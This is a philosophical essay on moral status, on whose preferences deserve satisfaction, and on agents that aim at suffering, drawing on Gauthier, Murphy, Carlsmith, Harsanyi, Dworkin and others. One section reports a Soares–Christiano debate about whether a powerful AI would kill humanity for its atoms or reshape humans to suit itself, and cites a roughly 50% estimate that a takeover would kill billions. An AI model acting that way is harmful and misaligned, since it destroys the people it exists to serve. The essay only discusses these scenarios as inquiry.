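In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier treats morality as a set of limits that self-interested people would agree to because each does better when everyone keeps to them. He assumes that the people making the bargain take no interest in one another's interests. Each must have something to offer and be disposed to keep a fair agreement with others who will keep it too. A ruthless trader who cares about nobody but always honours his contracts might meet this standard, while someone who cares deeply about others but has nothing to offer them would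 not. Gauthier acknowledges that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality.

Kant requires an ability to take morality seriously, Rawls an ability to want to be fair, and Gauthier a readiness to keep beneficial bargains. None of them requires the inclusive concern that Ann has for Ben, or goals that we would admire. Rawls comes nearest to requiring a shared value, but he requires only the capacity to hold one.

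### Murphy's psychopath

Kant wrote that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead, and that their humanity would dissolve into mere animality. He did not think anyone was in this condition, but Murphy (1972) argued in *Moral death* that psychopaths are.

The standard diagnostic checklist for psychopathy includes superficial charm, pathological lying and manipulativeness, as Sinnott-Armstrong notes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*. Philosophers usually have a simpler character in mind. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* (2008) describes the psychopath as someone who can reason about what to do but cannot grasp moral considerations or control himself in light of them. Real people with the diagnosis may not fit this description, and researchers disagree about how much moral understanding they have.

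Murphy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rights in the strict sense belong to moral persons, who make claims on one another and accept responsibilities in return.
2. To be a moral person, you must be able to care about your responsibilities. It is not enough to know what they are.
3. A psychopath may know what his responsibilities are, but he can't care about them.
4. Therefore he is not a moral person, and he has no rights for us to violate.

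Murphy concluded that the psychopath's moral position is like that of an animal. He was more cautious about acting on this conclusion, since a state that could take away people's rights on a psychiatrist's word would be dangerous to everybody.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which has some merit. When one person wrongs another, the victim could usually have wronged the culprit instead. The philosopher Michael Thompson describes ordinary thinking about such cases in terms of pairs of "potential mutual wrongers", and adds that there can be any number of such pairs. If wronging could happen only within these pairs, nobody could wrong a being that could not wrong anyone.

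But psychopaths may still be able to wrong people. If one of them cheats you out of your savings, you will probably feel wronged rather than just unlucky. Baxter (2017) argues that the most extreme psychopaths never learn to recognise other people as sources of value, so they are not morally responsible for ignoring other people's interests and it is inappropriate to resent them. Yet Baxter thinks moral reasons apply to their choices in a way that they don't apply to an animal's. If that is right, psychopaths are not as far outside the moral community as Murphy supposed.

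The word "person" may also be ambiguous. Sapontzis (1981) distinguishes a moral concept of a person, which we use in assigning rights, duties and respect, from a metaphysical one, and thinks that people who speak of "personhood" often misunderstand how the two are related. Even if the psychopath is not a person in the sense of someone who can take responsibility, it takes a further argument to show that he is not a person in the sense of someone with rights.

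### Infants, animals and people who will never reciprocate

Nobody expects a newborn baby to accept any responsibilities. Murphy could say, like Rawls, that babies will be able to accept them later. But some babies have a fatal illness and will not live to be two, and few people think it would be less wrong to hurt them. Some people also have cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never understand a moral rule. We must either reject Murphy's first premise or say that these people have no rights, which most people find much harder to believe than the premise.

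Murphy's defenders might reply that these people have done nothing to deserve exclusion. This is true but irrelevant, because Murphy's argument was about what the psychopath is unable to care about. A psychopath who was born that way, or became that way as a small child, did nothing to deserve exclusion either.

A different defence is that disabled people have rights because they are human. T. M. Scanlon gives a version of this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which raises the question of who must be able to reject them. For humans who will never have that ability, he says that being born to human parents gives us a strong reason to treat them as we treat other humans. This defence also includes psychopaths, since they were born to human parents.

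Alice Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, criticises the practice of deciding whether a being counts morally by checking each individual for the relevant abilities. She calls this approach moral individualism and thinks it fails to do justice to our relationships with either animals or human beings. Many parents of severely disabled children would recognise the complaint, since their love and protection do not depend on the child's abilities. But if we gave up individual tests altogether, it would be difficult to say anything about a being that was not human and had no relationship with us, and we would still want to know whether it could feel pain.

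Another problem for Murphy is that comparing psychopaths to animals justifies excluding psychopaths from moral concern only if animals have no moral status. If a dog's pain matters in itself, a psychopath with the same moral standing as a dog still has a claim not to be hurt for fun.

Scanlon suggests that beings who can't reason might have trustees. We could ask whether someone speaking for a cat, say, could reasonably reject a principle that allowed us to set fire to cats. He does not insist on this approach. He also considers the possibility that we have strong reasons not to hurt animals without exactly owing it to them. On either view, the cat's suffering counts although the cat will never do anything for us in return. (A trustee for a psychopath would have an easier job, as the client could at least give instructions.)

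Korsgaard, who argues that animals matter to themselves, agrees with Kant that only rational beings can make moral laws, but she denies that the laws must therefore protect only rational beings. Parliaments pass laws to protect babies, even though babies can't vote or stand for parliament. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) goes further, arguing that Kantian ethics entails animal rights, whatever Kant believed. *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021), also in the Kantian tradition, gives animals a kind of associate membership in the moral community.

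The ability to reason may still give a being additional moral claims. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a person as a being that can think of itself as lasting through time and has plans. Killing a person interrupts those plans. On this account, most animals have an interest in not suffering but none in staying alive, so killing one is much less wrong. That last claim is contentious, since a dog that dies young misses years of walks even if it never planned them. Still, the account suggests that a being may need only feelings to have a claim against torture, but something more to have a claim against interference with its plans. Rawls could then be right about who is owed strict justice even if he is wrong about who counts morally.

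### Losing a right without losing moral status

People sometimes say that a murderer has forfeited his rights, which does not imply that he no longer matters, though it is easy to infer one from the other. John Locke came close to doing so in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he says that people may destroy a murderer as they would a lion or a tiger. But we may shoot a lion that attacks us even though it has forfeited nothing, broken no agreement and done nothing wrong.

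If a mugger attacks you with a knife, you may hit him, and you may probably kill him if there is no other way to save your life. Philosophers say that he is liable to defensive force, meaning that he has no complaint if you use it. But if you knock him out, tie him up and call the police, then burn him with a cigarette while you wait because you feel like it, he does have a complaint. If he had lost his moral status when he drew the knife, there would be nothing wrong with burning him.

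Jeff McMahan distinguishes being liable to harm from deserving it. A person can deserve harm even if it does no good, but he is liable to harm only if it serves some further purpose, such as stopping an attack for which he is responsible. The attacker is therefore not liable to the cigarette, and in McMahan's view he is not liable to be killed if a shove would have worked as well. Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong instead argue that an attacker may be liable to defensive harm and still keep a humanitarian right not to be harmed unnecessarily. On both accounts, using the cigarette on him would wrong him.

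Some may say that the mugger deserves to suffer for what he did. But there is a limit to how much he deserves to suffer, and hardly anyone thinks that private individuals may punish him for their own amusement. Saying that he deserves punishment also treats him as responsible for his actions, which we don't think bricks or lions are.

For McMahan, an attacker is liable only if he is responsible for the threat he poses, and Murphy's psychopath, who can't grasp moral reasons, may not be responsible. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in her 1991 article "Self-Defense" that if someone will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him, he has lost his right that you not kill him, even if the attack is not his fault. Her view makes it easier to explain why you may defend yourself against the psychopath. McMahan would need another justification, perhaps that it is less bad for one attacker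 to die than for several victims to die.

Neither explanation requires us to deny that psychopaths count morally. *Psychopathy and criminal responsibility* (2008) proposes excusing severe psychopaths from crimes that violate other people's moral rights, on the ground that they lack moral rationality, and considers whether the state could confine them by other means, such as involuntary civil commitment. We already detain some people with dangerous infections, even though they have not forfeited any rights. Because they have moral status, we are supposed to give them decent food and release them when they are no longer infectious.

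### An agent that only hates

The reader in 2018 gave no answer about the being "motivated purely by hatred". Suppose that it wants only for its neighbours to do badly.

Hatred usually feels like something. If this being can also suffer, whether from a burn or from frustration, it has moral status on the first view. If it is a machine that feels nothing and its hatred is only a tendency to do damage, it has no such status, and Mogensen would count its goals towards its welfare only if it had some emotion. The emotion need not be pleasant. Mogensen suggests that a theory of this kind can treat aversion as the opposite of desire, so that a being does badly when the things it is averse to happen. A being that hated others and never enjoyed anything would then do badly whenever something good happened to the people it hated.

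Kant's view of a purely hateful being depends on what "purely" means. Many people have spent years thinking about nothing but an enemy and then given up their hatred. If this being could do the same because it came to see that its hatred was wrong, it has the capacity Kant cared about, even if it never uses it. If nothing except hatred could ever move it, it lacks both that capacity and Rawls's sense of justice. Rawls could still say that we owe it compassion and humanity if it can suffer.

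A being with no motive except hatred does worst on Gauthier's view. In Ann's valuation, a hater gives a negative weight to other people's welfare. A man who enjoys his own life and gives his neighbours' welfare a weight of −0.5 would value a deal worth +10 to each side at 10 − 5 = +5, so he would accept it. The being motivated only by hatred places no value on its own gain, so with the same weight it would value the deal at −5. It would give a negative value to any deal that benefited its neighbours. Gauthier's bargainers are indifferent to one another, but this being objects to their gains, so they cannot reach an agreement for mutual advantage with it.

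If a being that enjoys others' pain attacks its neighbours, they may fight back, and kill it if nothing less will stop it. If it will attack whenever it gets the chance, they may lock it up for good. But suppose it can feel pain itself, and a prison guard burns its hand every evening to pass the time, which protects nobody. Anyone who thinks that feeling is enough for moral status should say that the guard wrongs the prisoner, even though it would enjoy seeing him do the same to another prisoner. On Gauthier's theory, the guard breaks no agreement with it, since it was never going to make one. Most people will take this as a reason to doubt that Gauthier has described the whole of morality.

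## Should we give other minds what they want, whatever it is?

A prisoner who enjoys other people's pain has a claim not to be burned, but that doesn't mean anyone should help him get what he wants. Still, it would be odd to care about a being and take no interest in its aims. If we want to help it, how far should those aims guide us?

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a dilemma for anyone who wants to help others impartially. One option is to give them whatever we think makes a life go well, such as pleasure or friendship. We will then sometimes override their wishes, even when they have thought carefully and want nothing bad. The other option is to give them whatever they would want on reflection, but then we may end up working towards any goal, however pointless or horrible we think it. Carlsmith dislikes both options but thinks the first is less bad.

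### When people want something other than their own good

Carlsmith imagines that you want to do something for his sake. You can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity will one day create a utopia he won't live to see. The cruise would presumably do more for his welfare. He asks you to choose the utopia and warns that the cruise would make him furious.

Like Ann at the concert, people often want things that don't benefit them personally. A man may want his sister not to suffer even if he will never hear how she is. Anyone who promotes only his welfare will ignore this wish, which may be the one he cares about most.

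In another of Carlsmith's examples, you can give five units of pleasure each to Sally and Bob, or nine units to Sally and none to Bob. Sally wants pleasure for herself. Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too, so they both prefer the second option. If Bob uses Ann's formula, he will prefer the second option when the weight he gives Sally's pleasure is more than 1.25. The table uses a weight of 2.

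| | Five each | Nine for Sally |
|---|---|---|
| **Sally's pleasure** | 5 | 9 |
| **Bob's pleasure** | 5 | 0 |
| **Total pleasure** | 10 | 9 |
| **How Sally values the result** | 5 | 9 |
| **How Bob values the result** | 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 | 0 + 2 × 9 = 18 |
| **Total of their valuations** | 20 | 27 |

A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible will give Sally and Bob five each. Both will be angry when they find out, and only the hedonist, who acted for their sake, will like the result.

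The economist Ng (1999) gives the hedonist some support in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, arguing that if we go by preferences that include a pure concern for others, we count some people's welfare several times. In the bottom row, Sally's nine units count once for her and twice more through Bob. If helping Sally made Bob happy, Ng would count his happiness but not his concern for her. This is a fair objection to the total of 27, but we can see which option Sally and Bob prefer without a total.

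A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes, could reply that pleasure really is good for Bob and that he is mistaken. This might be paternalism, but there would at least be a fact for the paternalist to be right about. Carlsmith thinks the problem is worse for subjectivists, who hold that what is valuable depends on someone's attitudes, usually as they would be after reflection. Suppose a grandmother gives little Billy a guide to wildflowers when he wanted an Xbox. A subjectivist can't say that she is right whatever anyone's attitudes. She and Billy want different things for him, and she gets to choose because she has the money.

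Carlsmith compares such a helper to Johnny Appleseed, who became famous in America for planting apple trees in many places. A farmer might be pleased to have some apple trees but still prefer cherries.

This sort of imposition is usually mild. Carlsmith points out that nearly every theory of welfare stays close to what people like. It is hard to imagine someone who is wholly indifferent to pleasure, and a friendship that neither friend cares about is not a friendship. Billy will probably be glad of the book if the alternative is nothing. It is more worrying when someone wants to be left alone. Carlsmith has met people who believe that, side effects apart, they have a duty to push him into a machine that would give him wonderful experiences, and to trap him there against his will. (He adds that they are extremely nice and that he doesn't expect them to try.)

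### Tennis balls and paperclips

The obvious remedy is to give Billy the Xbox and, more generally, to assume that your welfare consists entirely of getting what you would want on reflection.

Some of what people want seems worthless, however. Carlsmith imagines a man who wants the number of tennis balls in a distant box to be even, although he will never find out. Many philosophers doubt that adding a ball would do this man any good. But when Carlsmith pictures the man hoping, praying and weeping over the box, Carlsmith feels happy to add one. He likes plenty of things that would look silly to aliens, and he would want them to be as obliging to him. Adding a ball takes almost no effort, though, and he is less sure that he would give up as much to fix the box as he would to help somebody flourish in a more conventional way.

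Carlsmith feels much the same about a version of the paperclip maximiser that has emotions. It lies awake in its robot bed, hoping for more paperclips and imagining them glinting in the sun, and he would gladly make it a few that it will never know about. But when he imagines it without feelings, as a mobile factory whose software turns raw material into paperclips, his sympathy disappears. Both versions aim at the same thing, so if the preference was what deserved our help, it is hard to see why removing the feelings should make a difference.

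Mogensen thinks that getting what we want benefits us only when the prospect appeals to us, and nothing appeals to the factory. But someone who excludes the factory for this reason no longer counts preferences in themselves, only those that come with something else we care about. Without that extra requirement, it is hard to know which things to exclude. We can predict a good deal about a washing machine or a forest fire by supposing that it has a goal, but few people want to make sacrifices for either.

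Even among people, a rule of satisfying everyone's preferences can fail to give any guidance. Carlsmith mentions a puzzle about a city of saints, each of whom wants only whatever would best satisfy the city as a whole. Because each saint's preference depends on the others', a helper who asks them all what they want won't learn what to do. Carlsmith doesn't think this refutes the theory, since preferences about preferences cause problems for other theories too.

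He is more troubled by beings that don't exist yet. Suppose you have enough steel for 1,000 paperclips. Building a paperclip maximiser would use 300 paperclips' worth, and it could then make the other 700. Its goal is for paperclips to exist, whether or not it makes them, so it would prefer that you skip the robot and make all 1,000 yourself. Perhaps, then, you can satisfy its preference without its ever existing. But infinitely many other possible agents don't mind whether they exist either, and for every goal that one of them has, another has the opposite. We avoid these conflicts if we count only agents who do exist, though any paperclip maximiser we build will prefer that we had used its steel for paperclips.

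A person who served the preferences of existing agents would still have to serve whatever goals those agents happened to have. Carlsmith imagines a machine, in a part of the universe he will never visit, that produces one AI after another, each with a randomly chosen goal. He pictures himself rushing to rearrange his own surroundings for their benefit, and after a while wondering whether he should build a utopia instead.

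### The sadists and the desert

The case that finally puts Carlsmith off involves a patch of desert. Many sadists, scattered across the universe, want there to be suffering in it. They will never see the desert or learn what happens there, so they will get no pleasure from it, and we can set aside whether a sadist's pleasure is good in itself. They simply prefer a universe in which the suffering occurs. (This makes them harder to fob off than sharks, which would probably be content to chase artificial fish that feel nothing.)

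One might reply that the victim wants not to suffer far more than any sadist wants her to suffer. That may be true, but it only affects how many sadists it takes. Suppose that the victim loses 100 units and each sadist gains 0.01. In Ann's formula, this means that a sadist gives the victim's welfare a weight of just −0.0001. For *n* sadists, the sum is:

Net gain = 0.01 × *n* − 100

With 1,000 sadists the net result is −90, and with 10,000 it is 0. One more sadist brings it to +0.01, and a preference utilitarian should then arrange for the victim to suffer. With a million sadists, the net gain is 9,900. If each sadist cared half as much, it would take twice as many to outweigh the victim's suffering, but a big enough universe could contain that many.

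Earlier versions of the objection involved more familiar hatreds. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable even to know that a certain minority is present. A utilitarian might have to approve of removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases were unrealistic, since no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering, and that our ordinary moral principles were not designed for unrealistic cases. But as Chang says, nobody's desire has to be unrealistically intense. However weak the hatred and however great the suffering, a high enough ratio of haters to victims will make the haters' combined desires outweigh the suffering, and that ratio is easier to reach if the victims are few.

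Changing how we add up preferences would not be enough to protect the victim. A rule that tiny gains never combine to outweigh a disaster for one person would protect her from sadists who gain 0.01 each, but not from two fanatics who gain 100 each. It is also unclear how to compare the strength of preferences in very different minds. If we gave every being an equal say, by counting the fulfilment of its dearest wish as 1, the victim would be in more danger than before, because two sadists who cared about nothing except the desert could outvote her.

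No such adjustment would help us tell the sadists from harmless people. Carlsmith compares the sadists with a crowd of paperclip-lovers who all want the same patch of desert turned into paperclips, against the wishes of a conservationist who wants it to stay sand. If the conservationist feels as strongly about the sand as the victim does about her suffering, the adjustment would treat both crowds the same way.

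| | The sadists | The paperclip-lovers |
|---|---|---|
| **What they want in the desert** | Somebody's suffering | Paperclips |
| **Gain to each of them** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Loss to the person who objects** | 100 | 100 |
| **Result for 10,001 of them** | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Most of us would treat the two cases differently because of the first row, but only the other rows enter into the calculation.

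Amartya Sen made a similar point about welfare in 1979, in an example that Chang retells. Suppose a government can either tax a richer person to help a poorer one, or let the poorer person torture the richer one and enjoy it. We can choose the amounts of tax and torture so that each person ends up with the same level of welfare either way. Someone who can consider only those levels has no reason to prefer the tax.

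### Leaving some preferences out

Perhaps we should refuse to count what sadists want, but Carlsmith asks whether that would be arbitrary. The point of serving other minds' preferences was to avoid imposing our will on them, and sadists are among those minds. John Harsanyi, Ronald Dworkin and Robert Goodin all tried to justify excluding such preferences by something more than distaste.

Harsanyi, an economist and preference utilitarian, held that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what that person would want on reflection. He recognized that a sadist might still want to hurt others on reflection, so he excluded all preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians care about what others want because of goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, a malicious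 man remains a member of the moral community, but his malicious preferences do not count.

This is persuasive as a claim about what we owe the sadist. It would not work as a claim that getting his way does him no good, since Harsanyi let people's own preferences settle what is good for them. But sympathy alone does not explain where Harsanyi draws the line. Suppose a landlord wants to evict a family, either to build a golf course or because he hates them. Either way they lose their home, and anyone who sympathises with them will be sorry. Harsanyi would count the landlord's wish for a golf course and ignore his spite, so he has to judge the landlord's motives. Some motives on Harsanyi's list are also hard to judge. Resentment is on it, for example, but few of us would want to ignore slaves' resentment of their masters. Harsanyi admitted that moral philosophy could use a better theory of which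 interests are legitimate.

Dworkin, a legal philosopher, wanted to filter preferences by whom they are about, not by how nasty they are. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), as summarised in BLTC Research's *Preference*, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He would count only personal ones, to avoid "double counting". In 1981 he gave the example of Sarah, whose many admirers want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. If we try to satisfy the admirers, Sarah will get extra under a system that was supposed to treat everyone equally. A Nazi's wish that Jews should get less raises the same problem.

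H. L. A. Hart objected that this is not double counting, because the admirers' wishes are their own and ignoring them would be unfair to the admirers. Dworkin replied that the phrase only summarized his argument. He thought utilitarianism appeals to us because it counts everybody's preferences equally. Anyone who accepts it for this reason must think the Nazi is wrong about justice, and cannot consistently try as hard to satisfy the Nazi's preference as to satisfy somebody else's taste for poetry.

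Dworkin's filter excludes the desert sadists' wish, which is about what happens to another person, and treats them no worse than Sarah's admirers. But it also excludes the wishes of many decent people. Bob's wish for Sally is external, and so is Carlsmith's wish for a utopia that he won't see, so Carlsmith would get the cruise instead. It is unclear how the filter applies to the paperclip-lovers, because their wish about an empty desert concerns neither what they get nor what other people get. Motives can also be mixed. Dworkin discussed people who don't want to pass pornography on the way to the grocer. They may want to keep nakedness special in their own lives and may also disapprove of their neighbours, and he doubted that anyone could separate the two motives.

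Dworkin was writing about what governments should count, and a rule that suits a government may be a bad one for choosing presents. But his rule still depends on the idea that everyone has an equal claim, which is an attractive moral view that a sadist might not hold.

Goodin, a political theorist, hoped to find grounds for ignoring some of a person's preferences among that person's other preferences. He called this laundering. He liked it better than relying on rights, which he compared to a "No Trespassing" sign. Rights can stop a society from acting on people's contempt for their neighbours, but by then the society has already put the contempt on the scales, and Goodin thought that this was disrespectful in itself. He suggested five grounds for laundering, which are less useful in the desert than they are in ordinary politics:

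- People sometimes choose badly because they lack information, so their choices don't show what they really want. The sadists, however, know exactly what they are asking for.
- People may agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else does the same. But the victim can't reach the sadists, so they would gain nothing from her restraint.
- Somebody may wish to be rid of a desire, as many addicts do. The sadists are quite happy with theirs.
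- A preference may depend on another that its owner won't admit to. Goodin argues that a sadist who likes to humiliate men needs society to recognise their dignity, since otherwise he might as well kick a dog. The desert sadists want only suffering, so a dog would do.
- The purpose of counting preferences may itself rule some of them out. Here Goodin borrows Harsanyi's argument from sympathy.

Only the last of these excludes the desert sadists, and it appeals to a sympathy they don't have. Goodin accepted that we might want to launder someone's preferences more thoroughly than their other preferences would justify, and that we would then have to rely on our own ideals.

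Any test for which desires to satisfy seems to rely on some of our own values if it rules out those of a contented, well-informed sadist. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to serve other minds without judging what they want, but it is hardly a reason to let the sadist's victim suffer.

Some filters override people less than others do. Chang would also leave malicious preferences out of the measure of social welfare, but argues that we can do so without giving up the Pareto principle, which says that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. We could give the principle priority and apply a filter only when people disagree. Sally can then have her nine units, because she and Bob agree. We can still ignore the sadists, because their victim in the desert objects.

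Chang concedes that such a scheme breaks some of the formal conditions that theorists sometimes impose. Small changes in preference can also have abrupt effects. If the filter excluded all external preferences and Bob came to slightly prefer the equal split, his concern for Sally, which had been decisive, would no longer count at all. That is untidy, but it seems better than choosing an outcome that angers both of them on the grounds that it is good for them.

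### Do people care what fish want?

People have rarely had to choose between sadists and deserts, but they constantly affect creatures weaker than themselves. In 2023, in the comments on the essay where Soares told his parable of the ants, he and Christiano argued about what humans want for such creatures.

Christiano did not dispute that an AI might lack concern for others, but he objected that Soares seemed too confident that a powerful AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. (Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.) Humans are the only intelligent minds we have been able to observe, he said, and they care at least slightly about what even powerless creatures want. He meant that we care a little whether actual cows get what they actually want, not just that we like how cows look, since in that case we could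 replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist.

Soares doubted that humans care in quite this way. He said he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship. He expected humans who met a young alien civilisation to teach it about friendship too, rather than simply grant its wishes. He also pointed out that there are many ways to satisfy a preference, some of them disastrous. If a being gave us exactly what we asked for, perhaps only the most careful people would do well. He also asked whether a baby would ever grow up if such a being satisfied its preferences.

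Christiano thought ordinary people would handle this sensibly. If some creatures really dislike the way we are trying to help them, we should try something else. We don't need a complete theory of what a species would want after long reflection to discover that it would rather not die. He suspected some utilitarians would help people in a way those people considered as bad as murder, but he thought most humans would ask first. Soares came to give slightly more credence to the idea that an AI would keep humans alive and alter them to suit itself.

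In Carlsmith's terms, Soares would give the fish a wildflower guide, and Christiano would at least ask whether they wanted an Xbox. Both may be right about some people, but neither offered much evidence. Humans kill an enormous number of cows, and Christiano said we do this because it helps us achieve other goals. That is consistent with a very faint concern for cows, but it also suggests that faint concern does not protect them from people who want to eat beef.

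Another commenter wished chickens well and would have spent a large part of their own money to end factory farming, but would not have minded a future without chickens. These views are compatible, because someone can want every living chicken to get what it wants without thinking that there should be more chickens. Christiano's concern was likewise for agents that already exist, and does not extend to the infinitely many that could exist. One participant thought that this limit was why such concern would not last, since after enough reflection people might see no reason to favour the creatures that happened to exist over better ones they could create. Christiano disagreed, and neither view can currently be tested.

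### Leaving others to their own goals

We can also take account of what others want by keeping out of their business. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith calls some preferences "meddling" because they are about what someone else does in the space that is properly theirs. If you play noise music in a soundproof cellar and your neighbour wants you to stop, his preference is meddling, even if he is right that the music is bad.

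Utilitarians tend to interfere because they care how good the whole world is, including what happens in other people's homes. Carlsmith observes that a utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, kill everyone now alive, because rearranging their atoms could produce more pleasure. The paperclip maximiser would kill us for a similar reason. Carlsmith thinks most human ethics is different, and that much of it is about how to live alongside people whose goals we don't share.

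He imagines someone who wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers. Its members don't suffer, but they aren't very happy either, and they spend everything they have on paperclips. He thinks the newcomer should probably leave them alone, even if the newcomer could take over their factories and use them for something much more fun. The newcomer does not have to adopt their goal or help them pursue it.

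Boundaries also help with the desert. If anything belongs to the victim, her body does, so the sadists would be meddling however many of them there were. Whether the paperclip-lovers may have their way depends on who owns the desert. If they bought it fairly, the conservationist is the one meddling. We can reach these conclusions without adding up anyone's preferences or deciding that the sadists don't count. The sadists can keep their own land, but they may not torture anyone on it. Carlsmith says that we are often justified in crossing one boundary to stop someone from violating another inside it, as when we enter a house to rescue a child.

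But somebody has to decide where the boundaries go. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor staple-lovers. A sadist who owned the whole desert might ask why his property rights don't extend to his victim's body. The natural answer, that her suffering matters more than his property, again relies on our own values. Carlsmith accepts that this kind of tolerance is not a fully "neutral arbiter". He also doesn't think it is enough for a good future, since people could respect one another's property perfectly in a world without love or joy.

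Respect is still much less to ask for than shared goals. Paperclip-makers and musicians can live on the same street if they leave each other's garages alone, and they can trade. But this works best between parties who can help or harm each other. In 2021 Carlsmith warned that if we reduced all our concern for others to cooperation, we would be wrong about how to treat those who have no power. Christiano's slight concern for what a cow wants does not depend on the cow respecting boundaries or keeping bargains, which it cannot do.

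Carlsmith himself would go a long way towards helping others on their own terms, especially those who already share the world with us, and he leans heavily towards giving Billy the Xbox. He would not force apple trees on anybody. But he admits that he would put most of his effort into helping those who want the sort of thing he has to offer, and that a paperclip maximiser might reasonably complain that this is not quite impartial.

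## Does a being that aims at its own suffering have moral worth?

The sadists wanted somebody else to suffer in the desert. The reader in 2018 also asked about an agent that wants to suffer as much as possible. Nobody else gets hurt, so protecting a victim can't be our reason for refusing to help it, unless the agent counts as its own victim.

If the agent really suffers, anyone who thinks feelings are enough for moral status will say it has moral status. But it isn't obvious that anything could both suffer and have suffering as its goal. Suffering seems to involve wanting things to be different, and this agent has things the way it wants them.

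### Pain and suffering

People often feel pain without suffering. Kauppinen (2019), in *The World According to Suffering*, gives the example of stepping on a Lego brick. He contrasts this with having an infected wisdom tooth, when he couldn't sit, stand or lie down, and could think of nothing else.

Some people seem not to mind pain at all. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't pull away from pinches and pinpricks. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, considers whether they put up with unpleasant pain for the sake of something else, but it is unclear what that could be, or why they would then say that the pain doesn't bother them. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that they have lost a general capacity to care whether their bodies come to harm. Doctors have described only a handful of these patients,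 some of whom also had trouble understanding speech, so the evidence is thin. But people on morphine often say something similar, that the pain is still there but no longer troubles them. If a creature sought out pain of this sort, its pursuit would be no more worrying than a harmless hobby.

On one account, these patients lack a desire for the pain to stop. *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue* (Brady 2021) defends a definition of suffering that requires two desires. The first is a desire not to be having a sensation, which together with the sensation makes up an unpleasant experience. The second is a desire for this whole experience not to be happening. A critic objected that anyone who scratches a tiny itch would then be suffering. Brady replied that wanting the itch to stop is enough to make you scratch, even without the second desire. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews,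 a reviewer of Brady's book *Suffering and Virtue* likes the implication that we can relieve suffering by ending either the sensation or the desire to be rid of it.

Kauppinen thinks Brady ties suffering to the wrong desire. A mother whose child has died wants her child back, but she may not want her grief to end, because grief seems to her the right response. Kauppinen holds that people suffer when they feel an aversion to their situation that affects how they experience everything else, and they see no way to change that situation for now.

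Brady and Kauppinen agree that a sufferer wants to change something, though they disagree about what. An agent that aims at its own suffering must therefore have conflicting desires, because overall it wants to be in a state that it can't help wanting to escape.

It is odd but not contradictory for a being to aim at its own suffering while wanting it to stop. A swimmer in a freezing lake can long to get out and still be determined to stay in. Kauppinen discusses a repentant criminal who hates his hard labour and wishes it would stop, but also thinks it just that he has to do something he hates.

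Kauppinen allows that the criminal might be a little glad to be suffering, but calls the whole idea "borderline paradoxical". Gladness is pleasant, so it tends to make the suffering milder, and an agent that wants to suffer as much as possible would do better without it. Suppose that every 10 units of misery bring an agent 3 units of gladness at achieving its aim. Its net suffering is then only 7 units, so it needs more misery to make up the difference. If every 10 units of misery brought 10 of gladness, it could never suffer on balance.

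### The pain-lover, the penitent and the self-hater

Some agents that seem to aim at suffering really aim at something else, such as the pleasure a masochist takes in pain. Klein (2014), in *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, argues that many people have felt this kind of pleasure, for example when wiggling a loose tooth or eating very hot chillies. He sets aside cases in which someone merely endures pain to get something else, as the Roman hero Mucius Scaevola did when he held his hand in a fire to intimidate his enemies. He also sets aside cases in which the pain just happens to release chemicals that feel nice. In the remaining cases, people find the painfulness itself pleasant, typically when it is at the edge of what they can bear.

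Klein distinguishes enjoying pain from being pleased that one is in pain. A patient who wakes from an operation may be delighted that his leg hurts, because it means the surgeon didn't amputate, but he doesn't enjoy the pain. The pain-lover does enjoy it, so she may hardly suffer at all unless she goes too far. Her taste is stranger than Ben's taste for concerts, but we can be glad for her in the same way.

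The penitent does suffer, but for the sake of something else. In an example from the philosopher Richard Kraut, a man who feels guilty about his past crimes punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job, which makes him miserable. A poet might stay in a wretched love affair because it gives her good poems. Nietzsche, as Brady describes him, urged people to seek out suffering so that they could overcome it.

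Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, imagines a self-hating man in a bar who wants to do badly. The man knows some philosophy, and he says he wants his welfare to be below zero for its own sake, not because he has done wrong and deserves it. Skow thinks it would be hard to deny that the man wants this.

The main theories of welfare give different verdicts on what happens when these people succeed.

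| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The pain-lover** | Good for her, if she enjoys the pain more than she dislikes it | Good for her, since she gets what she wants and has no strong wish for the pain to stop | Probably good for her, if pleasure is on the list, though a life of nothing else would lack friendship and knowledge |
| **The penitent or the poet** | Bad for them, unless enough pleasure follows | Depends on whether the wish for penance or poems outweighs the wishes that the suffering frustrates | The suffering is bad for them, but real amends or a fine poem might make up for it |
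| **The self-hater** | Bad for him if he is miserable, and his wanting it makes no difference | The wish he fulfils counts in his favour, and his longing for the misery to stop counts against him | Bad for him whether he wants it or not, and few people would call it a worthwhile achievement |

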